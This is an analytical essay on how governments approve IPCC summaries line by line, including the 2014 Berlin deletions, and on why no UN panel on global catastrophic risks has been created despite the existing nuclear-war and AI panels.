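### An approval session

An approval session usually lasts about five days. Before it begins, governments comment in writing on an earlier draft, which the authors then revise. According to Hannah Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* (2024), the final version often reaches delegates only a day or even an hour before the session. Releasing it earlier gives governments more time to prepare objections, but if the organisers release it too late, delegates spend the first morning complaining.

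Staff project the draft onto a screen and highlight the first passage. Its authors, seated on the podium beside the chair, explain the evidence. Delegates then ask questions or propose new wording, and the authors judge whether each proposal is consistent with the full report. The passage is agreed when nobody else asks to speak.

If a few countries still object, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the hall or in a corridor. A larger dispute goes to a "contact group" in a separate room, with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any compromise goes back to the full meeting. If no compromise is possible, according to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, governments can delete the sentence or note the disagreement in the summary or the minutes.

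The authors can refuse wording that the science does not support, and governments that overrode them would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. This keeps false statements out of the summary better than it prevents vague wording or omissions, because a delegate can ask for a deletion without defending a scientific claim. As a last resort, the authors can threaten to leave, which is how the philosopher John Broome and other authors saved a paragraph on climate justice in 2014.

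Once the summary is approved, governments accept the full report without debating it sentence by sentence. Acceptance means that they consider it "comprehensive, objective and balanced" (IPCC fact sheet, 2024). IPCC rules require the cover to state that governments have not approved the report in detail. The authors may then change the chapters only to correct minor errors or to make them consistent with the summary, and must list those changes in writing.

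Few governments take a large part in approving reports. On average, 111 have attended the session that approves the final summary of each assessment, and most countries send one person, who cannot be in two contact groups at once. Hughes found that the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the interventions in the 2021 and 2022 sessions. The last session of that cycle, in 2023, ended 49 hours late, and IISD reports that this led to complaints that the session was not inclusive. A summary described as approved by all governments is therefore mostly the work of its authors and about 30 countries.

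### What governments cut in 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on mitigation. Governments were also negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement, and they removed two kinds of material from the summary that could have affected those talks.

The first was a set of figures showing greenhouse gas emissions by country income group. UN climate negotiations had used only two groups, developed and developing countries, and only developed countries had binding targets. Grouping countries by income drew attention to fast-growing emissions in middle-income countries such as China. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the session, told the Associated Press (2014) that governments feared the figures could be used to hold them responsible for emissions.

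A contact group discussed the figures for three days without agreeing, and governments then deleted them and the related text. According to Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, Broome blamed a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, and other accounts also name China.

The opposition extended beyond a few large emitters. The minutes of the session (IPCC, 2014) list 13 countries with reservations about income groups, including Saudi Arabia, India, Egypt, Bolivia and the Maldives, but not China. Third World Resurgence also reports a methodological objection that assigning a country permanently to one group, regardless of its emissions per person, could distort the results. This criticism is reasonable, but a caveat under each figure would have addressed it.

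The other cut was to a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who shared responsibility for drafting the section, described the cut in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). The full meeting reached the section at about 10 p.m. on the Friday, and delegates were unwilling to work through it. The co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. The group removed almost three quarters of the text, including nearly all the examples, and the full meeting approved the rest at about 3 a.m.

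Stavins did not blame particular countries. Nearly everyone in the room rejected text that conflicted with their negotiating position, and in some cases one or two countries were enough to remove an example. Many delegates were climate negotiators, so they were editing an assessment of their own work.

The co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the full report was unaffected. Both points are true, but the authors agreed in the middle of the night, when the alternative was no summary at all, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were satisfied. Some of them later published the deleted figures in *Science*. The information was still available, but governments had kept it out of the document that officials were most likely to read.

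### Drafts compared with approved texts

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts and final versions of all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. Politically sensitive passages often grew the most. For example, findings on an apparent slowdown in warming grew from 54 words to 128. The Berlin section on cooperation was a clear exception, shrinking from 677 words to 233.

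Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. The summary's authors made 598 before the session, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made during the session more often added policy-relevant points and examples. One of the researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary, so the research team knew the reasons for the changes but was also judging a process he had helped to run.

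Governments can weaken a sentence by adding to it, so length is a poor measure of strength. During the approval of the 2022 mitigation summary, Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked to add the word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions, which would limit them to uncaptured emissions. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use.

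Changing a single word can also weaken a finding considerably. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed removing "very" from the finding that human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. This would have lowered the minimum probability from 90% to 66% on the IPCC's scale, but the word stayed in.

Other unwelcome findings have survived the approval process. In 2013 the scientists writing the report on physical science wanted to state that warming is almost proportional to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed budget for future emissions. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the report. The scientists had expected this and prepared their evidence carefully. Governments approved the finding, and the text on it almost doubled in length.

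### Caution that starts with the scientists

IPCC reports could still be too cautious without government approval, because some of the caution comes from the scientists. Keynyn Brysse and three co-authors reviewed past climate predictions in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes and had overestimated less often. They suggested that scientists value restraint and scepticism, and so demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a mild one.

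Michael Oppenheimer, one of those co-authors, had described a related problem in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), which he wrote with three other researchers. That year the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists had no agreed way to model it. The summary mentioned this and warned that higher values were possible, but the numbers were easier to remember than the warning. *The Limits of Consensus* called for the IPCC to give such uncertainties and minority views as much attention as the points on which everyone agreed.

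The IPCC has since moved towards including extreme outcomes without changing its approval rule. In 2021 governments approved a summary stating, with low confidence, that sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. Government approval therefore doesn't always remove extreme outcomes, although this one was fairly easy to accept because it did not single out any country.

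### Does approval commit governments?

Supporters of line-by-line approval think it is worth the trouble because governments find it hard to dispute a text they have agreed to. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the process "a little jewel" because scientists can test their explanations on the people who will use them. *Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014), a response to the Berlin dispute by three IPCC authors, argues against shielding the process from governments because this would make the reports less relevant to policy.

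After approving the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a statement added to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed every finding. At the UN climate summit that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report. According to Aberystwyth University (2024), the four countries worried that their approval would look like official support for the 1.5°C goal.

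Approval didn't bind these governments to act, but it seems to have mattered, since they would otherwise have had little reason to distance themselves from the report. De Pryck notes that civil society groups also use approved summaries as evidence in climate court cases, where a government would have trouble dismissing findings its own delegates had accepted.

When government delegates approve a report, any commitment to its findings may not extend much beyond them. A 2025 study, *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, found that members of the British parliament underestimated how soon global emissions had to peak, although the British government had approved the IPCC's summaries.

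### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently fought over IPCC reports before they were written. *Delays and Disagreements* (Merner, 2025), by an observer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes delegates weakening scientific language as governments settled the outlines of the IPCC's next main reports in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. Governments have continued to dispute the timetable since then. The summary of the cities report, due in March 2027, will be the first in the current cycle to need line-by-line approval.

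A more serious failure took place outside the IPCC. The UN Environment Programme also asks governments to approve the summary of its *Global Environment Outlook*, a large report on the state of the planet. In October 2025 governments could not agree on a summary, and the agency published the full report that December without an approved one. Robert Watson, one of the scientists who led the report, accused the United States and other countries of hijacking the process. A consensus rule can leave governments without a summary when authors refuse to weaken their findings.

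### Why catastrophic risks would be harder

In an IPCC summary, the most extreme outcomes take up a few sentences among hundreds. Governments could delete those sentences and the summary would still be useful. A panel on global catastrophic risks would exist mainly to describe such outcomes, so deleting them would remove most of what it had to report.

Its authors would also find it harder to defend their text. If they wrote that estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5, a delegate could propose replacing this with "experts disagree about the size of the risk". The new sentence would be accurate, so the authors would have no scientific grounds for rejecting it, but it would give a government almost nothing to act on. The carbon budget survived in 2013 partly because the evidence for it was strong, and few findings about engineered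 pandemics or advanced AI have such strong evidence.

Some reports would also describe particular governments as the source of the danger. A report on nuclear war would have to discuss particular arsenals, and a report on AI would largely concern companies in the United States and China. In 2014 governments deleted figures that only grouped countries by income, and they would probably resist a sentence about a named country's launch procedures much more strongly.

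### Other ways to approve a report

The table compares the IPCC's rule with three alternatives.

| Rule | Who can remove a sentence? | What the report loses in authority |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any government that refuses to give way | Specialists may suspect that important findings are missing |
| Qualified majority | A minority above a set size | Outvoted governments can say they never agreed |
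| Recorded dissent | Only the authors; governments can have objections printed | Well-supported findings may look disputed |
| Independent report | Only the authors | Governments can ignore it without contradicting themselves |

A qualified majority would stop one or two countries from removing an example, as happened in Stavins's section. The 90% rule in Bressler and Alstott's design might not have kept the Berlin figures, though. If all 107 governments present had voted and the 13 with reservations had voted no, approval would have been 87.9%. A two-thirds rule would have kept the figures, but it would also let a panel approve a report on nuclear war over the objections of every nuclear-armed state, whose cooperation matters most.

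The IPCC already records dissent, but only as a last resort. This can work well against a lone objector. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia opposed wording that other delegates had worked out with the authors, but withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. In 2014, however, thirteen countries were willing to put their names in the minutes, so publicity deters a group less. A panel could go further and let governments object in print to any sentence but not delete it. A report on nuclear weapons might then carry nine objections on every page, but readers would at least know who objected and to what.

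Governments have chosen independent reports on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UN's AI panel, unlike the IPCC and IPBES, has no assembly of member states that sets its rules.

The International AI Safety Report, a separate review of research on the risks of advanced AI, follows a similar model. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio led the writing. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These advisers could comment on drafts, but the writers decided the final content.

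The report's main purpose is to bring evidence together. Bommasani argues that forming a scientific consensus is a different task, which no institution yet performs for AI policy. The report's focus on gathering evidence makes it quicker to write and leaves room for disagreement, which suits a subject on which experts are so divided. It also makes the report easy to ignore. The first full edition was published for the Paris summit in February 2025, where the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety.

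A panel on catastrophic risks could combine two of these methods. The authors would publish their own summary first, and governments would then negotiate a shorter statement of the findings they all accepted. Stavins suggested something similar when he urged the IPCC to draw more attention to the technical summary, which governments do not edit. Governments might endorse very little, and some would treat the negotiated statement as the only official one. But anyone could compare the two texts and see what governments had left out.

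## Why no panel has been created

No state is known to have submitted a draft resolution to create a panel on global catastrophic risks, which would be the first formal step. Governments have therefore never had to choose an approval rule for such a panel or explain why they don't want one, and the reasons it hasn't been created have to be inferred mostly from the panels that do exist.

### How the UN creates a panel

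A panel usually starts with one or two governments willing to draft a resolution and find supporters for it. Member states then negotiate the mandate, including what the panel will study, who appoints its members and when it reports. The UN secretariat estimates the cost, the General Assembly votes, and a UN office administers the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the UN General Assembly?* explains that the Assembly controls the UN's budget but otherwise mainly makes recommendations. It could create and fund a panel, but it couldn't make any government cooperate with one.

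Ireland and New Zealand took their proposal for a panel on nuclear war from submission to adoption in about ten weeks. They submitted their draft resolution in mid-October 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The disarmament committee approved it on 1 November, the secretariat published a cost estimate on 12 November, and the full UN General Assembly adopted it on 24 December. The campaign that led to the draft had taken about nine years.

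The AI panel took longer to negotiate. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an "arduous" two-year effort that began when Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023. The timeline on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page starts with a consultation in January 2025. A first full draft followed in March, and member states had gone through it five times by mid-May. The Assembly adopted the final text in August.

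Bressler and Alstott's design has been public since September 2023, so any willing government could have turned it into a draft resolution.

### What governments agreed in 2024

The best opportunity so far to create a panel was the Summit of the Future in September 2024, where governments adopted *The Pact for the Future*, a long set of commitments on international cooperation. Its second paragraph warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The UN General Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote, so governments are evidently willing to use the field's vocabulary.

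The July draft of this paragraph in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) warned that the world could tip "irreversibly" into persistent crisis. Over the summer, negotiators removed that word and added the point about human choices. The warning is still strong, but most definitions of existential catastrophe use irreversibility to distinguish it from other very bad outcomes.

Governments did not create a panel to assess these risks. Nobody had put a proposal for a general panel to them, so they did not reject one. Elsewhere in the Pact, they promised a stronger international response to "complex global shocks", but that promise mainly concerns what to do once a crisis has begun.

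The negotiations also show what opposition a proposal for a general panel might face. Global Policy Forum (2024) reports that the text went through five revisions and that Russia still tried to amend it on the day of adoption, to state that the UN should not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". Russia also complained that the coordinators had taken their text mainly from Western countries. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) names Iran, North Korea and Syria among the countries behind the amendment.

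These governments would dislike a panel on global catastrophic risks more, because its reports would discuss weapons programmes and laboratories inside particular countries and most of its proponents work in the West. In their 2021 review of Guterres's plans, Tørres and de Langen described a similar sensitivity in the UN's work on preventing conflict, where many countries do not want to be seen as places that might need prevention.

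### Objections that governments have raised

The table compares three panels that governments did create with the one they didn't.

| Factor | IPBES | Nuclear war panel | AI panel | Panel on all hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading governments | France | Ireland and New Zealand | Spain and Costa Rica | None known |
| Treaty or forum that would use the reports | Convention on Biological Diversity | Treaty banning nuclear weapons | Annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None |
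| Organised supporters | Biodiversity researchers | Scientists and disarmament groups | The Secretary-General's advisory body | A few researchers |
| Overlap with existing bodies | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes, with many |
| Position of nuclear-armed states | France proposed it | Three voted against | The United States objected after its creation | Unknown |
| Cost | Its own secretariat and budget | About $300,000 over three years | No dedicated budget | Roughly 5 million Swiss francs a year |

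Governments have raised three of the possible explanations as objections to other panels: overlap with existing bodies, opposition from nuclear-armed states, and cost. None of these objections stopped those panels from being created.

Overlap with existing organisations was one of the objections that delayed IPBES. Governments created a UN panel on AI in 2025 even though there were already other international efforts in the field. Rhodes and Kemp noted in 2019 that the UN's telecommunications agency had been holding annual AI summits since 2017, and that France and Canada were leading an effort to set up an international AI panel under the OECD. A general panel would overlap with many more organisations, including the WHO, the IPCC and the new panels on nuclear war and AI, so the objection would probably carry more weight against it.

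The nuclear-armed states could not veto the panel on nuclear war because the committee that approved it decides by majority, unlike other multilateral disarmament meetings, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*. Some of the opponents' close allies voted for the study, including NATO members Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Greece, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

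Nuclear-armed states may still discourage their allies from sponsoring a general panel, but there is no public record of this. The UK government objected that the aims of the nuclear study were "ill-defined and ambiguous", even though that study covers one hazard and has a list of effects to examine. A panel that also covered pandemics, AI and unknown risks would be much easier to criticise as vague.

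Britain also complained about the expense, although the sums were small. In the United Nations' *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39* (2024), the secretariat put the cost at $61,400 in 2025, $109,800 in 2026 and $128,900 in 2027. More than half of the total pays for producing two documents in six languages. The budget covers the chair's trips to New York, but not the other 20 members' travel or the studies the panel may commission.

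Bressler and Alstott's panel would cost roughly 5 million francs a year, at least 50 times what the nuclear panel costs in an average year. Cost may therefore help to explain why nobody has created a full intergovernmental panel, but it can't explain why there is no small independent one.

### Explanations that have to be inferred

The remaining explanations are inferences, and two of them fit the evidence better than the documented objections do.

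Nobody needs a general panel's reports for work they are already doing. No treaty or regular meeting deals with catastrophic risks as a whole, and few governments have a minister or ambassador responsible for all of them. By contrast, biodiversity negotiators could use IPBES's reports, and members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons had asked their own scientists what to study. The UN General Assembly resolution that created the AI panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups where the panel presents its report each year.

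Governments had a use in mind for the IPCC even before the climate convention existed, because the Assembly had asked it to suggest elements for a future convention. The AI example also shows that governments can create an audience whenever they want one. The lack of an audience is therefore probably more a sign that no government has made the subject a priority than a barrier in its own right.

A general panel also lacks organised supporters, whereas several groups backed the nuclear study. On the day of the committee vote, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024) criticised the American abstention. In Britain, UNA-UK, which campaigns in support of the UN, kept pressing the government to change its position after Guterres appointed the members. It also publicised a letter in which members of parliament urged the foreign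 secretary to reconsider.

Supporters of work on global catastrophic risks have money and good contacts. For example, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter by David Obura, the chair of IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. But there is no known campaign to persuade a government to propose a new panel. Many researchers in the field work on a single hazard and may reasonably prefer to spend their effort on a panel for that hazard.

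Governments may also think they already have what they need. The dates only partly support this. The nuclear panel, the AI panel and the first UN risk survey all came more than a year after Bressler and Alstott published their design, so they can't explain why nobody tabled a draft in that first year. Guterres's 2021 promise of a risk report could have reduced demand earlier, but no government is known to have given this as a reason. Now that all three exist, a diplomat who opposed a general panel could easily cite them as a reason not to create one.

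Distrust of the field's philosophy is the weakest explanation. Cremer and Kemp's criticism of longtermism and utilitarian thinking has been important among researchers, but Britain and the United States didn't raise it when they explained their opposition to other panels. Governments also accepted the term "existential risks" in the Pact. The dispute could still have hindered a panel indirectly by dividing the people most likely to campaign for one.

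### Obstacles in 2026 and 2027

A government would find it harder to propose the panel now than in 2023. The UN is short of cash, largely because some of its biggest contributors pay late or withhold money, and in 2025 Guterres launched UN80, a programme to cut costs and merge overlapping bodies.

The UN has little power to make its members pay. A country loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. A large contributor can therefore fall far behind before losing its vote.

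Even a very small new mandate needs its own funding decision. The secretariat had not included money for the nuclear panel in its proposed 2025 budget and could not identify anything to cut to pay the first $61,400, so it had to ask for an additional appropriation. The AI panel has to rely on existing resources and donations, and Spain offered to host its first meeting in person. A small panel can manage on such arrangements, but they would be a poor basis for an organisation with a permanent staff.

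The United States has also turned against the kind of institution that Bressler and Alstott used as a model. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 organisations, 31 of them part of the UN. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists all 66, including the IPCC, IPBES, the UN University and the board through which the heads of UN agencies coordinate their work. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law allows.

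The order does not name the nuclear panel, the AI panel or the UN Environment Programme, but the review behind it is continuing. The American position on the AI panel had already hardened by February 2026. The United States let the Assembly create the panel without a vote in August 2025, although the United Nations reported that it cast the only vote against another text that day. In February it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members, and its representative told the United Nations to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

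The argument that a risk falls outside peace and security would not exclude all of a general panel's work, because nuclear war clearly falls within that area. It would be a stronger objection to chapters on AI, which could be among the most important.

American opposition makes consensus unlikely but doesn't prevent a majority. In October 2026 the Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel voting against it. According to UN News' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026), governments had planned to approve the text by consensus in September, before the United States and a few others objected. New Zealand, which had co-sponsored the nuclear study, abstained from the October vote, so support for work on one hazard doesn't guarantee support for work on another.

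A general panel could therefore probably win a vote without the United States, but it would lack a major source of funding and the official cooperation of the country where many leading AI companies are based. American scientists could still take part, as they do in the IPCC's current assessment, and the United States could join under a later president.

The UN will also have a new Secretary-General from 1 January 2027. Guterres was closely involved in the risk report and in both new panels. A successor with other priorities could let the risk report lapse or give the panels less support, but new leaders also often look for ideas of their own. The nuclear panel's report and the review of the AI panel will both reach the Assembly in the session beginning in September 2027, and either could lead governments to discuss next steps.

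Relations between governments may matter more than who holds the office. *Crisis and Opportunity at the UN* (Firmin, 2026), in its account of the Assembly's high-level meeting in September, describes Trump musing publicly about whether to "annihilate" Iran. Governments seem unlikely to agree soon on how a nuclear war might begin.

### The case that nothing has been lost

One credible argument against a general panel is that single-hazard panels can recruit specialists and write for the officials who make decisions about that hazard. They can also work quickly, as the AI panel's first report shows, and cheaply, as the nuclear panel's budget shows.

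Separate panels also limit the damage from political disputes. The United States left the IPCC and IPBES, but its January order does not mention the asteroid warning network. If a single organisation had covered climate change, biodiversity and asteroids, a withdrawal over climate policy could have disrupted work on all three.

The IPCC's recent difficulties strengthen the argument against another large intergovernmental body. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that many delegates expected a routine business meeting in March but had the same kind of contentious debate as at every other session in the current cycle. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that by November, scientists working on the IPCC's reports had written an open letter about the funding and schedule. A new panel would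 compete with the IPCC for donors and some experts.

National assessments avoid most of these problems. A government can commission one without other countries' agreement, give its authors access to secret evidence and act on the results. A national assessment also avoids the danger of making the subject look like a project of international elites. The United States produced a broad study of catastrophic risk within two years of passing the law that required it, while no international body has produced a comparable one.

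Supporters of a panel can reply that most countries don't have the money or the specialists to assess every hazard themselves, and may not trust an assessment written for the American or British government. They can add that with separate panels, nobody would be responsible for comparing hazards or for studying how one disaster might cause another.

National assessments can also undervalue measures that benefit the whole world. Suppose a programme would cost £5 billion and save an expected 100,000 lives, spread evenly across the world's population. That is £50,000 per life saved. Only about 800 of those lives would be in Britain, so a British official who counted only domestic benefits would put the cost at more than £6 million per life. The programme might look like poor value in every national assessment even if it would be an excellent investment for governments that shared the cost.

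An international panel could make that calculation for everyone, but no scientific assessment, national or international, can make governments pay. The British government went further when it objected to the nuclear study, arguing that a panel could not bring the world closer to abolishing nuclear weapons. UNA-UK called this short-sighted, because evidence about the effects of a nuclear war could also inform arms control and efforts to reduce the risk of war. This reply is reasonable, but it supports the existing single-hazard panel and not necessarily a general one.

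The gaps between existing panels are the stronger reason for a general body. Governments could fill some of them by creating more single-hazard panels, but each would need a sponsor, an audience and its own funding. No sponsor has come forward for supervolcanoes, and none could for a hazard that nobody has noticed yet. Governments would have to agree only once to create a general panel, and its authors could then add a neglected hazard to their work without waiting for a country to champion it.
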